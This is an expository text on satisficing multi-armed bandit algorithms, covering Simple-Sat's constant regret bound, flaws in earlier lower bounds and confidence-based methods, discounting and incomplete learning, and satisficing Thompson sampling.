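An agent that seeks the best arm can stay on arm 3 forever without noticing its mistake, because arm 3's rewards are the same whether or not arm 4 is better. With a known threshold of S = 2.5, the agent can check whether its current arm is good enough using only that arm's rewards.

Suppose the agent is stuck on arm 2, whose mean is 2, because its first reward there was unusually high. Further pulls move the average towards 2, and sooner or later it drops below 2.5. After 64 pulls, the chance that the average is still at least 2.5 is about 1 in 30,000. The agent therefore finds out that arm 2 is not good enough simply by continuing to use it.

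Neglecting a good arm is harmless if the agent is using another good one. If the agent is using a bad one, it will soon leave and look again. The agents that tested each arm 16 times and then committed had linear regret because they ignored all later rewards. An agent that keeps comparing its current arm's average with the threshold S needs no extra pulls to do so, because it uses rewards from pulls it would have made anyway.

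### The Simple-Sat algorithm

Michel and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Simple-Sat. The agent first pulls each arm once. In every later round, if at least one arm's average reward so far is S or higher, the agent pulls the arm with the highest average. Otherwise, it pulls one of the K arms uniformly at random.

In the four-arm example, suppose the first rewards of arms 1 to 4 are 0.7, 4.2, 2.3 and 2.4. Arm 2 has the highest average, so the agent pulls it again. If every further reward from arm 2 is exactly 2, its average falls from 4.2 to 3.1, 2.73, 2.55 and then 2.44. After eight rounds, no average reaches the threshold of 2.5, so the agent picks an arm at random. If it picks arm 4 and receives 4, that arm's average rises to 3.2 and the agent stays with it. The agent has pulled arm 1 once and arm 2 five times, for a satisficing regret of 4.

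If the agent had picked arm 3 instead and received 3, that arm's average would have risen to 2.65, and the agent would probably have stayed with arm 3 permanently. Its standard regret would then grow by 1 every round, but its satisficing regret would not grow.

Unlike UCB1 and UCL, Simple-Sat has no growing bonus that brings it back to neglected arms. The agent returns to the other arms only if the average reward of the arm it is using falls below the threshold, which becomes very unlikely for a good arm as it is pulled more. After 100 pulls of arm 3, the chance that its average is below 2.5 is about 1 in 3.5 million.

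Simple-Sat never becomes certain and never stops checking, as Reverdy and colleagues argued for agents with δ = 0. But it checks the arm it is already pulling, so checking does not require pulling any other arm.

### Why the regret stays bounded

Write g_i for the shortfall S − μ_i of an arm below the threshold, and h for the exceeding gap μ* − S. If h is strictly positive, then for every horizon T

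R_S(T) ≤ Σ ( g_i + 2/g_i + 2g_i/h² )

where the sum runs over the arms below S. The proof needs one fact about averages. After n pulls, the chance that an arm's average is too high by ε or more is at most exp(−nε²/2), and the same holds for an average that is too low. This is true of normal rewards with variance 1 and of rewards between 0 and 1. Added up over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, these probabilities form a geometric series whose sum is at most 2/ε².

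Michel and colleagues sort the pulls of a bad arm i into three events.

1. The agent pulls arm i in the opening rounds, when it tries every arm. This happens once.

2. The agent pulls arm i because its average is the highest and is at least S. The average is then too high by at least g_i. Each such pull gives the agent one more reward from arm i, so there can be at most one of them after exactly n rewards. The expected number of these pulls is therefore at most the sum of the error probabilities over n, which is at most 2/g_i².

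3. The agent pulls arm i at random because all the averages are below S. In such a round, arm i and the best arm each have a probability of 1/K. Over the whole run, the agent therefore expects to make as many random pulls of arm i as of the best arm. But whenever it pulls the best arm at random, that arm's average is below S, and so too low by at least h. By the same counting as before, the expected number of such pulls is at most 2/h².

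In the third event, the agent pulls a very bad arm at random. Such an arm is seldom overrated, but its rewards don't limit how often the agent may pull it this way. However, the more often the agent pulls it at random, the more often it also tends to pull the best arm, whose average soon rises above S and ends the random rounds. This works even if the agent doesn't know which arm is best.

Adding the three parts gives E[n_i(T)] ≤ 1 + 2/g_i² + 2/h², and multiplying by g_i gives the theorem. The bound does not depend on the horizon T because the proof counts errors by the number of pulls of an arm. In the 2017 proof for satisfaction in mean reward, an error had a probability of about 1/t in round t, and these probabilities add up to log T.

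For the four-arm example, with S at 2.5 and h at 1.5, the limits on the expected number of pulls are:

| Arm | First pull | Average too high | Random rounds | Total pulls | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 4.9 |

The total satisficing regret is at most about 9.1 at any horizon. Using the exact probabilities for normal rewards instead of the exponential bound lowers this limit to about 3.2, of which 2 comes from the first pull of each bad arm.

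Exploration is therefore finite, but the bound can be large. If S is 3.9, only arm 4 meets it, by a margin of 0.1, and the bound rises from 9.1 to about 1,150. Nearly all of that comes from the term with h. Michel and colleagues show that the term 2/g_i is unavoidable up to a constant factor, since every algorithm has at least that much regret on some problem. They leave open whether the term with h is necessary.

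*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the constant bound for Simple-Sat to some problems where the means change over time. One condition is that a single arm stays above S throughout.

### The error in the logarithmic lower bound

In the four-arm example, the 2017 lower bound for δ = 0 implies a satisficing regret of at least 1.75 log T, or about 16 at T = 10,000, while Simple-Sat's regret never exceeds 9.1.

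The contradiction is in the growth rate, since a quantity that always stays below 9.1 cannot increase like 1.75 log T. The figure of 16 alone does not prove a contradiction, because the 2017 bound contains a term that vanishes only as T grows and so guarantees nothing at any particular horizon.

Michel and colleagues trace the error to the step that treats satisficing as equivalent to the problem of Anantharam and colleagues. With two satisficing arms, the agent in that problem pulls two arms per round and has to find the best pair. Suppose it has settled on arms 3 and 4, but the mean of arm 2 is 3.1. Then arm 2 belongs in the pair instead of arm 3, and the agent loses 0.1 in every round. The agent can never rule this out completely, so it has to keep testing arm 2.

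A satisficing agent pulls one arm per round, so it needs only one good arm. If it has settled on arm 4, the mean of arm 2 could be 2, 3.1, 10 or any other value without making that choice a mistake, so the agent has no reason to pull arm 2 again.

The 2017 bound is too high even for agents that explore forever. The rules that Lai and Robbins constructed in 1985 are designed to find the best arm, and they pull each inferior arm at the minimum rate for that task. In the long run, they pull arm 2 about ½ log T times, a quarter of the number the 2017 bound requires for satisficing, which is an easier goal. Counting arm 1 as well, the satisficing regret of such a rule grows like 0.58 log T, which is below the 2017 bound even though the rule ignores S.

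The settings also differ. Reverdy and colleagues study a Bayesian agent and use a measure of regret that depends on its beliefs, so Michel and colleagues warn that the bounds are not directly comparable. This difference doesn't resolve the problem with the lower bound, because the two measures of regret agree for normal rewards when δ = 0. The 2017 lower bound and the theorem for Simple-Sat also both apply to fixed means. A constant bound would be harder to obtain for regret averaged over many possible sets of means, because the bound grows without limit as the means approach S.

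The 2021 correction to the 2017 paper does not mention this lower bound, as Michel and colleagues point out.

### Why this does not contradict Lai and Robbins

If S lies between the best and second-best means, only the best arm is satisficing, so Simple-Sat's standard regret is also bounded. In the four-arm example with S = 3.5, multiplying the proof's limit on each arm's pulls by that arm's gap to the best arm, then summing, gives a standard regret of at most 65 at any horizon. The Lai–Robbins lower bound for the same arms is about 3.7 log T, which passes 65 after about 50 million rounds.

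Both results are correct because the Lai–Robbins bound applies only to agents that do well on every problem in the family, and Simple-Sat with S = 3.5 does not do well on all of them. If the mean of arm 3 were 5 instead of 3, both arm 3 and arm 4 would exceed the threshold. The agent might then settle on arm 4 and incur 1 unit of standard regret per round.

The Lai–Robbins proof relies on such a modified problem, but an agent that knows only one arm has a mean above 3.5 can rule that problem out. Once the average of arm 4 has stayed near 4 for long enough, the agent has strong evidence from arm 4 alone that no other arm is better.

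So even in the case that the 2017 scheme calls a standard bandit, exploration can end if the agent knows S and uses it.

### Earlier results with a known dividing line

The idea is older than satisficing bandits. Bubeck and colleagues credit it to two papers that Lai and Robbins published in 1984, a year before their logarithmic bound. *Optimal sequential sampling from two populations* covers two arms when the agent knows both reward distributions but not which arm has which. *Asymptotically optimal allocation of treatments in sequential experiments* allows more arms and assumes that the agent knows a value separating the largest mean from all the others. In both cases, Lai and Robbins obtained bounded regret using tests that compare how likely the rewards are under competing hypotheses. With a separating value, the hypotheses are that an arm's mean is above or below that value.

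Bubeck and colleagues replaced these tests with plain averages. Their agent is given the best mean μ* and the gap Δ between it and the second-best mean, from which it computes a separating value, μ* − Δ/2. For two arms, it pulls the arm with the higher average if that average is above the separating value, and otherwise pulls each arm once. Its standard regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ at any horizon. No agent given the same values can do much better, because its regret on one of two mirror-image problems approaches at least 1/(4Δ) over long horizons.

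This also explains why knowing Δ alone was not enough in the earlier problem with a good and a bad world. In the bad world, the agent needs a threshold between −Δ and 0 so that arm 1, which always pays 0, passes, while in the good world it needs one between 0 and Δ so that arm 1 fails. No single threshold works in both worlds, but an agent that also knows μ* can tell which one to use.

For more than two arms, Bubeck and colleagues make the random choice uneven. When every average is below the line, the agent picks each arm with a probability inversely proportional to the square of its apparent distance from μ*, so it rarely wastes a round on an arm that looks hopeless. It also needs only a lower limit ε on the gap instead of the gap itself, with ε at most 1, and its regret is then at most

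Σ ( Δ_i + (32/Δ_i) · log(5/ε) )

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Simple-Sat is the version with S as the dividing line and an even random choice. Michel and colleagues also adapt the uneven choice to satisficing, but they note that an agent would have to know some of the gaps to gain much from it.

### When the threshold equals the best mean

The theorem for Simple-Sat requires S to be strictly below μ*. If the two are equal, the term with h is infinite, and the algorithm itself fails. The best arm's observed average is below its true mean about half the time, however many pulls the agent has made. Each time this happens, the agent goes back to choosing at random, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

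A different algorithm is needed for this case, and for a while the literature disagreed about what was possible. Theorem 8 of Bubeck and colleagues concerns an agent that knows μ* but not the gap. It covers two arms with normal rewards, variance 1 and a best mean of 0. According to the theorem, for any strategy and any horizon T there is a problem with a gap Δ of at most 1 on which regret is at least

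log(T/139) / (2Δ)

The gap may depend on T, so this does not prove that regret must grow without limit on a fixed problem. The difficult problem at a million rounds can have a much smaller gap than the difficult problem at a thousand. Even if the theorem were true, an agent could have bounded regret on each fixed problem, with a ceiling that rises faster than 1/Δ as the gap shrinks. Bubeck and colleagues were aware of this, since they credit Lai and Robbins with a 1984 strategy that needs only μ* and has bounded regret, and they conclude from Theorem 8 that its ceiling must rise faster than 1/Δ.

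Garivier and colleagues write that the claimed log T dependence is incorrect and that Bubeck and colleagues later revisited the theorem. The printed proof appears to lose a factor of Δ. The theorem bounds regret multiplied by Δ, and regret is Δ times the number of mistakes, so the proof should weight mistakes by Δ², but the lemma it uses weights them only by Δ.

In an appendix, Garivier and colleagues give an algorithm that knows only μ* and has bounded regret. After pulling each arm once, the agent treats an arm as a candidate if its average is greater than

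μ* − √(4 log n_i / n_i)

where n_i is the number of times it has pulled that arm. If there are candidates, it pulls one of them at random, and if there are none, it pulls every arm once in order.

The square-root margin is 0.96 after 10 pulls of an arm, 0.43 after 100 and 0.17 after 1,000. Its main difference from the UCB1 bonus is that it depends on how many times the agent has pulled the arm and not on the round number, so it does not grow while the agent pulls other arms.

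The best arm fails the test after n pulls with a probability of at most 1/n², and these probabilities add up to less than 2 over an endless run. An inferior arm may pass for a while, but once the margin has shrunk to half the arm's gap, further passes become exponentially rare. The total regret is at most

Σ ( 36 · log(17/Δ_i) / Δ_i + 3Δ_i )

This is about 180 at any horizon for the four-arm example with a known best mean of 4. Garivier and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/Δ for two arms, so the logarithm of 1/Δ is the only part of the gap dependence that might be avoidable.

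Satisficing regret and standard regret are the same when the threshold S equals the best arm's mean reward, μ*. Michel and colleagues note that an adaptation of this algorithm therefore gives constant satisficing regret even in this case.

### An index that adds up surpluses

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, approached the problem from research on human and animal choice. In every round, their agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

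n_i · (average reward of arm i − S)

This index is the sum, over all pulls of the arm, of the reward minus the threshold. In the earlier run of the four-arm example, arm 2 starts with a surplus of 1.7 and loses 0.5 with every reward of 2, so its index is −0.3 after five pulls. Arm 4, with a first reward of 2.4, has a higher index of −0.1, so the agent moves to arm 4 without a random choice.

Because the index is multiplied by n_i, the agent tends to try less familiar arms when every arm's average is below the threshold, since an arm with few pulls has had less chance to build up a large deficit. When several arms average above the threshold, the agent tends to choose the one it has pulled more often. With a threshold of 0.3, for instance, an arm that has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls has an index of 0.7 and beats an arm that has averaged 0.6 over two pulls, which has an index of 0.6.

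Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove two propositions for rewards of 0 or 1. First, if some arm is above the threshold, then with probability one the agent eventually pulls only such arms. This is the weaker sense of stopping, and it would allow the expected number of bad pulls to grow. Second, standard regret stays below a constant if S is exactly halfway between the best and second-best means.

The proof of the second proposition is not fully rigorous, as noted in a footnote. It treats the number of pulls of each arm as fixed and the sums of rewards as normally distributed, and the paper relies on simulations to confirm the result.

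The conclusion still holds for any S strictly below μ*. Each pull of the best arm raises its index by h on average, so the index may dip at first but has a lowest point, whose expected depth is finite. The agent pulls a bad arm only while that arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's, so it never pulls the bad arm again once that arm's index has fallen below this lowest point for good. A bad arm's index falls by g_i per pull on average, so the expected number of pulls before this happens is finite and does not depend on T.

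For comparison, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also simulated policy satisficing, a rule that pulls the arm with the highest average if that average is above the threshold and otherwise picks an arm at random. This rule is essentially Simple-Sat, whose constant bound Michel and colleagues proved several years later.

### Experiments with twenty arms

Michel and colleagues tested several algorithms with a reachable threshold. Their plots include Sat-UCB, an extension of Simple-Sat that also handles thresholds no arm can meet, and Sat-UCB+, a simplified variant for which they have no proof of constant regret, but not Simple-Sat itself. Like Simple-Sat, both algorithms pull an arm whose average is at least S if there is one. If several arms qualify, they choose the one with the largest share of its confidence interval above S.

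The two main settings have 20 arms each, with normal rewards and a standard deviation of 1. In the first, the means rise in equal steps from 0 to 0.95 and the threshold is 0.8, which four arms meet. In the second, arm i has a mean of √(i/20) and the threshold is 0.92. The paper lists three satisficing arms for this setting, but by its formula a fourth just qualifies, with a mean of 0.922. The second setting is harder because the relevant arms lie closer to the threshold.

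For comparison, they ran four other algorithms:

- UCB1
- UCL
- the version of UCL that Reverdy and colleagues designed for satisfaction in mean reward
- UCBα, which tries to identify the best arm while keeping regret low

Averaged over 100 runs, the satisficing regret of all four comparison algorithms kept growing in both settings because they kept exploring arms below the threshold. The regret of Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ levelled off, and Sat-UCB+ did best. Results were similar when rewards were 0 or 1.

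Oddly, the satisficing version of UCL did worse than the ordinary one. This may be partly because of how it chose among eligible arms. The 2017 paper doesn't specify a rule for this, and Michel and colleagues tried several before keeping the one that worked best, pulling every eligible arm once before recomputing the set. A bad arm can be eligible because of its bonus alone, and this rule makes the agent pull it. Sat-UCB, by contrast, uses a bonus only when no arm's average reaches S.

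A third setting had one arm with a mean of 1, nineteen with a mean of 0 and a threshold of 0.5. Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ performed equally well there, and UCBα's regret was also close to constant.

A theorem guarantees that Sat-UCB's regret stays bounded, and the experiments show that it can level off within a practical number of rounds. This would not have been obvious from the theorems alone. For example, the proven ceiling on Simple-Sat's regret is about 750 in the first setting and 1,730 in the second. In the first setting, an agent that always picked arms at random would take about 2,200 rounds to accumulate a regret of 750.

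### Every arm may still need a trial

Michel and colleagues stress that an agent with a threshold still has to explore every arm in the worst case, including the bad ones, but that it explores less because the amount of exploration no longer depends on the horizon. Simple-Sat pulls each arm once before it uses the threshold. In the four-arm example, the agent loses 2 units on these first pulls, well over half of the sharper limit of 3.2.

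An agent could skip some of these trials by staying with the first arm that looks good enough and moving on only when that arm's average falls below S. It might never try the other three arms if it started with arm 4, but if it started with arm 1, it would have to try at least one more and couldn't use the threshold to choose which.

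## Stopping when confident enough, and what this overlooks

With a known threshold below the best mean, an agent can stop exploring even if it accepts no doubt (δ = 0). According to the 2017 paper, however, an agent can stop because δ is above 0. Whether its regret then stays finite depends on which mistakes count toward it.

### The mistakes that the 2017 results leave out

Reverdy and colleagues leave out mistakes in two places. One is their regret formula, which doesn't count pulls of a bad arm while the agent believes, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the arm meets the threshold.

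With normal rewards and no prior information, this exemption makes very little difference. Further pulls of a bad arm tend to lower the agent's belief in it, and then the exemption ends. For arm 2 in the four-arm example, whose mean is 0.5 below the threshold, the expected number of exempt pulls over an endless run is less than 0.05 when δ = 0.05, which amounts to a loss of about 0.02 units.

The other, far more important omission is that the theorems cover only the rounds in which the probability of picking a bad arm is above δ. With δ = 0.05 and a shortfall of 0.5 per pull, an agent could lose 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 units per round without breaking the guarantee. Over a million rounds that adds up to 25,000 units, whereas the published limit on total regret for the four-arm example is 50.

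The loss that the theorem leaves uncounted is at most 25,000, and usually much smaller. But the paper concludes from these theorems that regret is finite, which doesn't follow.

### How a good arm gets shut out

Suppose two arms have means of 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.05. The (S, δ)-satisficing algorithm uses an error level of δ/3, so each arm's index is its average plus 2.13/√n_i.

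Suppose the good arm's first reward is −2.7. Its index is −0.57, which is below S, so the arm is not eligible. The bad arm's first reward is −0.4 and its index is 1.73, so the agent pulls it again. If the bad arm's average settles at −0.5, its index drops below 0 after 19 pulls. Neither arm is then eligible, so the agent pulls the one with the highest index, which is the bad arm at −0.01. The good arm's index stays at −0.57 while the agent isn't pulling it. The bad arm's index falls towards −0.5 with more pulls but stays above −0.57, so the agent never pulls the good arm again.

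A first reward below about −2.6 from the good arm can have this effect, and the chance of such a reward is roughly 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. The agent occasionally returns to the good arm when the bad arm's average later dips, but usually it never pulls the good arm again.

After 100 pulls of the bad arm with an average of −0.5, the agent gives it a chance of about 3 in ten million of meeting the threshold. It keeps pulling that arm only because the other one looks even worse. The 2017 formula therefore counts these pulls as regret, and expected regret grows in proportion to T even by the paper's own definition. Over a million rounds, the average loss from this behavior can reach about 440 units. Hardly any run loses that amount, since most lose only a few units and about one in 1,100 loses half a million.

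The δ-sufficing algorithm has the same weakness. In the four-arm example, it can permanently stop choosing arm 4 if that arm's first reward is below about 1.04, which happens with a probability of 0.15%. In 100 runs, the number used in the 2017 paper, there is an 86% chance that no such reward occurs.

The fallback rule causes the failure in the two-arm example. If the algorithm picked an arm at random whenever no arm was eligible, as Simple-Sat does when every average is below S, it would soon try the good arm again. The counting argument for Simple-Sat would then apply, and satisficing regret in this example would stay under 12 units at any horizon. The fixed error level would do no harm there, because the agent can use the threshold to recognize that it should try another arm.

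The δ-sufficing agent has no threshold to warn it. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that agents of this kind fail quite generally. They model customers who arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, and choose one. Each customer gives each product an index somewhere between

average − √(η/n) and average + √(η/n)

where n is the number of reviews and η is a fixed number that sets the width of the interval. The customer picks the product with the higher index. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 2017 paper's δ-sufficing algorithm is the case in which everyone uses the upper end and η = ½ · log(2/δ), which is about 1.84 for δ = 0.05.

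If there are enough initial reviews, and neither product's mean is too close to 0 or 1, then with some fixed probability no customer ever picks the better product, no matter how many customers arrive. For a given gap between the products and a given number of initial reviews, this probability is at least of order exp(−c·η), where c is a constant. Regret is therefore at least proportional to T. Lowering δ makes this failure rarer, since exp(−c·η) is a power of δ, but no fixed δ above 0 eliminates it.

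Banihashem and colleagues also show that customers who use the upper end do not do much worse than this. Their regret is at most of order T · exp(−c′·η) + η, where c′ is another constant. The first term stays small only if η grows like log T, and then the rule is essentially UCB1, which never stops exploring. Even a few such optimists benefit the other customers. If only a fraction q of customers use the upper end, the second term becomes η/q and the first keeps its form. Customers who use the lower end do about as badly as those who use the plain average.

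### The 2021 correction

The 2017 proofs also repeat the error in the original UCL proof, which treated the number of pulls of an arm as independent of its rewards. If the number of pulls is fixed in advance, the chance that an arm's average is at least 1.96 standard errors too low is 2.5%. But the agent checks the average after every reward, and the chance that it is that low at least once in the first 100 pulls is roughly 20%.

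So the confidence has to hold at a random number of pulls, which requires a wider margin. Reverdy and colleagues take this margin from an inequality that Garivier and Moulines had proved for bandits whose means change over time. The inequality covers every number of pulls from 1 to t by dividing that range into blocks, each 1 + ε times as long as the one before, and adding up one error probability per block. With ε = 1 the blocks double in length, so 10 of them cover a thousand pulls, 20 cover a million and 40 cover a trillion.

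The number of blocks grows like log t. To keep the total error at δ, the agent has to divide δ among them. Because the probability of a normal error falls exponentially with the square of the margin, the squared margin needs to grow only like the logarithm of the number of blocks, which is log log t. The corrected index is

average reward of arm i so far + (σ/√n_i) · √( 2/(1 − ε²/16) · log( log((1+ε)t) / (δ′ · log(1+ε)) ) )

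where δ′ is δ/2 for the δ-sufficing algorithm and δ/3 for (S, δ)-satisficing, and ε can be any number between 0 and 4. The limit on the pulls of an inferior arm, again leaving out the rounds in which the agent picks it with a probability of at most δ, becomes

8σ²/(Δ_i²(1 − ε²/16)) · log( log((1+ε)T) / (δ′ · log(1+ε)) ) + 1

For (S, δ)-satisficing, the shortfall g_i takes the place of Δ_i.

For a δ-sufficing agent with a gap of 1, a variance of 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this gives:

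| Horizon T | Original limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 16 pulls | 53 pulls |
| 10⁶ | 16 pulls | 58 pulls |
| 10¹² | 16 pulls | 64 pulls |

Most of the increase in the limit is one-off. After that, multiplying the horizon by a billion adds only 11 pulls, and the limit doesn't reach 100 until T is about 10⁸²². For arm 2 under (S, δ)-satisficing, the limit rises from 73 pulls to 222 at a thousand rounds and 245 at a million.

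Reverdy and colleagues reply that the limit will "effectively be constant" in any realistic application, and that the qualitative result of the 2017 paper stands. They are right about the growth of the formula, since the difference between 58 pulls and 64 is too small to matter. But the correction keeps the old way of counting, so it doesn't fix the larger problem that the theorems leave out some rounds.

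It also changes the algorithm's behaviour in a way that its authors don't discuss but that can be deduced from their formula. While the agent neglects an arm, n_i stays fixed and log log t keeps growing, so the arm's index grows without limit. The index of an arm in constant use approaches its mean, because n_i grows much faster than log log t. Eventually the neglected arm has the higher index and the agent pulls it. The corrected δ-sufficing algorithm therefore tries every arm infinitely often and no longer settles.

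The returns are extremely rare. Suppose δ and ε are as before, arm 3 of the four-arm example has an average of 3 after 15 pulls, and the agent is using arm 4, which has an average of 4. The 16th pull of arm 3 comes at about round 180 million. If arm 3's average stays at 3, the 17th comes at about round 20 trillion.

The older Lai–Robbins theorem shows that the uncounted rounds must matter for this agent. Under this theorem, an agent whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit must pull each inferior arm about log T times. If the corrected limit applied to all pulls of inferior arms, on average and on every bandit, the agent would meet that condition, but the limit would eventually allow fewer pulls than the theorem requires. So on at least some bandits, the uncounted rounds add more regret than some positive power of T.

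The wider index makes lock-outs less likely and eventually ends them. In the two-arm example, a first reward of −2.7 from the good arm no longer keeps the agent away for long. But if the bad arm's average stays near −0.5, a first reward of −4.5 keeps the agent from trying the good arm again for about 590 million rounds. Only about one run in 3.5 million starts with a reward that low.

### Exploring first and committing later

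An agent could also separate the two tasks completely by testing the arms first, then choosing one and never switching. Michel and colleagues point out that this approach leads to linear regret. The amount of regret depends on how long the agent tests and on the horizon.

Take the two arms with means of 0.5 and −0.5 again. The agent pulls each arm m times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Testing costs 0.5 · m in satisficing regret, from the m pulls of the bad arm. The two averages come out in the wrong order with a probability of Φ(−√(m/2)), and in that case the agent loses 0.5 in every remaining round. The expected satisficing regret is

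0.5 · m + 0.5 · (T − 2m) · Φ(−√(m/2))

For any fixed m, the second term grows in proportion to T.

| Pulls of each arm before committing | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 2,040 | 2,040,000 |
| 40 | 20 | 22 | 1,960 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 | 35 |

Each row is close to the best choice for one of the three horizons. An agent that knows T can keep its regret low by testing longer when the horizon is longer, but the best m and the regret then both grow roughly like log T. The bound for Simple-Sat on the same two arms is 8.5 at every horizon.

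A flexible stopping rule has the same weakness. An agent might keep testing until it is 95% confident that an arm meets the threshold, then commit to it, which saves pulls when the evidence is clear. But if it commits to a bad arm with probability δ, its expected loss in each later round is δ times that arm's shortfall. To keep the total loss constant as the number of rounds T grows, δ must again be about 1/T, which requires a number of pulls that grows like log T.

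### When the future counts for less

A small chance of losing half a unit per round forever is a serious flaw only if the agent cares about the distant future. Economists usually assume that an agent values rewards less the further away they are. They multiply a reward t rounds away by β^t, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, a reward 100 rounds away is worth about 37% of the same reward now, and one 1,000 rounds away is worth almost nothing.

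In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), a seller can charge one of a few prices and doesn't know how well the product will sell at each. The seller has a prior belief, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted profit. Rothschild showed that even the optimal policy has a positive probability of settling on a price that isn't the best one.

In a small example, arm 1 always pays 0 and arm 2 pays +1 or −1. In a good world, arm 2 pays +1 three times out of four, so its mean is 0.5. In a bad world, it pays +1 one time in four, so its mean is −0.5. The agent knows all this and initially thinks the two worlds are equally likely. Each +1 triples the odds of the good world, and each −1 divides them by three. Arm 1 gives no information about which world the agent is in, so once the agent switches to arm 1, its belief stops changing and it has no reason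 to return to arm 2.

The optimal policy is to pull arm 2 until its losses outnumber its wins by some number k, and then to switch to arm 1 permanently. In the good world, the chance that this ever happens is (1/3)^k. The best k depends on how patient the agent is:

| Discount factor β | Excess of losses at which the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on arm 2 in the good world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 11% |
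| 0.99 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0.14% |

With β = 0.9 and two more losses than wins, the agent still gives the good world a 10% chance. If it kept exploring, it would at first lose 0.4 units per pull on average, and most of the possible benefit would come too late to justify that loss. Giving up is therefore the right decision on the evidence, even though the world is in fact good in some of these runs.

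Discounting thus gives a reason to accept one error probability rather than another, a choice the 2017 paper left to the user. The acceptable error here is roughly proportional to 1 − β, and 1/(1 − β) is a rough horizon for a discounting agent. For much the same reason, an undiscounted agent with a known horizon T needs an error of about 1/T.

Economists call it incomplete learning when an agent optimally settles for an inferior arm. Rothschild's result covered two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Banks and Sundaram extended it in 1992 to general rewards, but only for priors with finitely many possibilities. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for discounted bandits in general. The "endogenous data" in the title are data that the agent's own choices produce. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*,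 describe it as well known that with independent arms and any discounting, the agent always has a positive probability of optimally settling for an inferior arm.

The mechanism resembles the fixed-width index. As *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) notes, an optimal discounting agent pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index. This index depends on the agent's belief about the arm and on the discount factor, but not on the round number. A neglected arm's index therefore stays the same, and the agent returns to that arm only if the one it is using performs worse than expected.

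Two assumptions matter here, that the arms are independent and that future rewards are discounted. If the mean of every arm depends on the same unknown quantity, pulling one arm can reveal that another is better. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, calls it a myth that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning in general, and cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that learning is complete in the undiscounted case.

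A short planning horizon has a similar effect. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a series of agents each control a fixed number of rounds, see all the earlier data, and do what is best for their own rounds. Exploring carries a small penalty, but an agent with two or more rounds can explore early and benefit later. Even so, for any fixed number of rounds per agent, the series has a positive probability of failing to learn which arm is better on essentially every problem.

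### Satisficing as a response to impatience

When Rothschild's seller settles on the worse price, it does so as a by-product of maximising. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, instead have the agent aim for less than the best arm from the start, because an agent that discounts future rewards may not have time to find the best one.

Their simplest example has a huge number of arms and no noise. Each arm's reward is a fixed number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, does badly here. It picks each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that arm being the best. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than every tried one, so the agent keeps trying new ones. Its average reward is one half, and with infinitely many arms its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − β)).

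Suppose the agent instead keeps the first arm that yields at least 1 − x. The search takes about 1/x rounds and loses about half a unit in each. Afterwards the agent loses x/2 per round on average, or at most x/(2(1 − β)) in total after discounting. The two losses are equal when x = √(1 − β), which makes the total regret at most 1/√(1 − β). This x shrinks as β grows, so a more patient agent should set a higher threshold. For β = 0.9999, the agent should accept anything above 0.99, and its regret is at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

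In the general version, Russo and Van Roy define satisficing regret at level D as

E[ Σ β^t · (μ* − D − reward in round t) ]

where the sum runs over all rounds from t = 0 on. This differs from R_S(T) in more than the discounting. The standard is relative, a distance D below the best mean, so the agent doesn't know its value unless it knows μ*. And the formula has no max, so a surplus in one round can make up for a shortfall in another. Adding D/(1 − β) turns it back into ordinary discounted regret.

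The agent aims at a target arm that is nearly as good as the best but easier to identify, such as the first arm within D of the best. Two quantities determine how much reward the agent loses while learning. The first, I, is the mutual information between the target and the unknown means, which measures how much the agent must learn to identify the target. If the arms' means are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and D = 0.05, I is about 4 natural-log units, however many arms there are. Identifying the best of a million arms takes 13.8 units, and this grows with the number of arms.

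The second quantity, Γ, is the price of information. For each round, take the expected shortfall of the agent's choice compared with the target, square it, and divide by the information about the target that the round provides. Γ is a discounted average of these ratios. The main theorem is that if the target's expected mean is within D of the best, then for any way of choosing arms

satisficing regret at level D ≤ √( Γ · I / (1 − β²) )

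The proof is short. The expected shortfall in each round is the square root of the product of that round's ratio and the information gained. The total information gained can't exceed I, which is all there is to learn about the target. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, then gives the bound.

Ordinary discounted regret is at most this amount plus the target's total discounted shortfall, which is at most D/(1 − β). A larger D makes the target easier to find but allows a larger loss from settling for it.

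Their algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, picks each arm with the probability that it is the target. With infinitely many arms, it draws a plausible mean for every arm tried so far and pulls the earliest-tried arm whose drawn value is within D of the best. If none qualifies, it tries a new arm. Russo and Van Roy tested it on 250 arms with D = 0.05, averaging over 5,000 simulations. Its regret per round fell much faster in the early rounds than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, with or without noise in the rewards.

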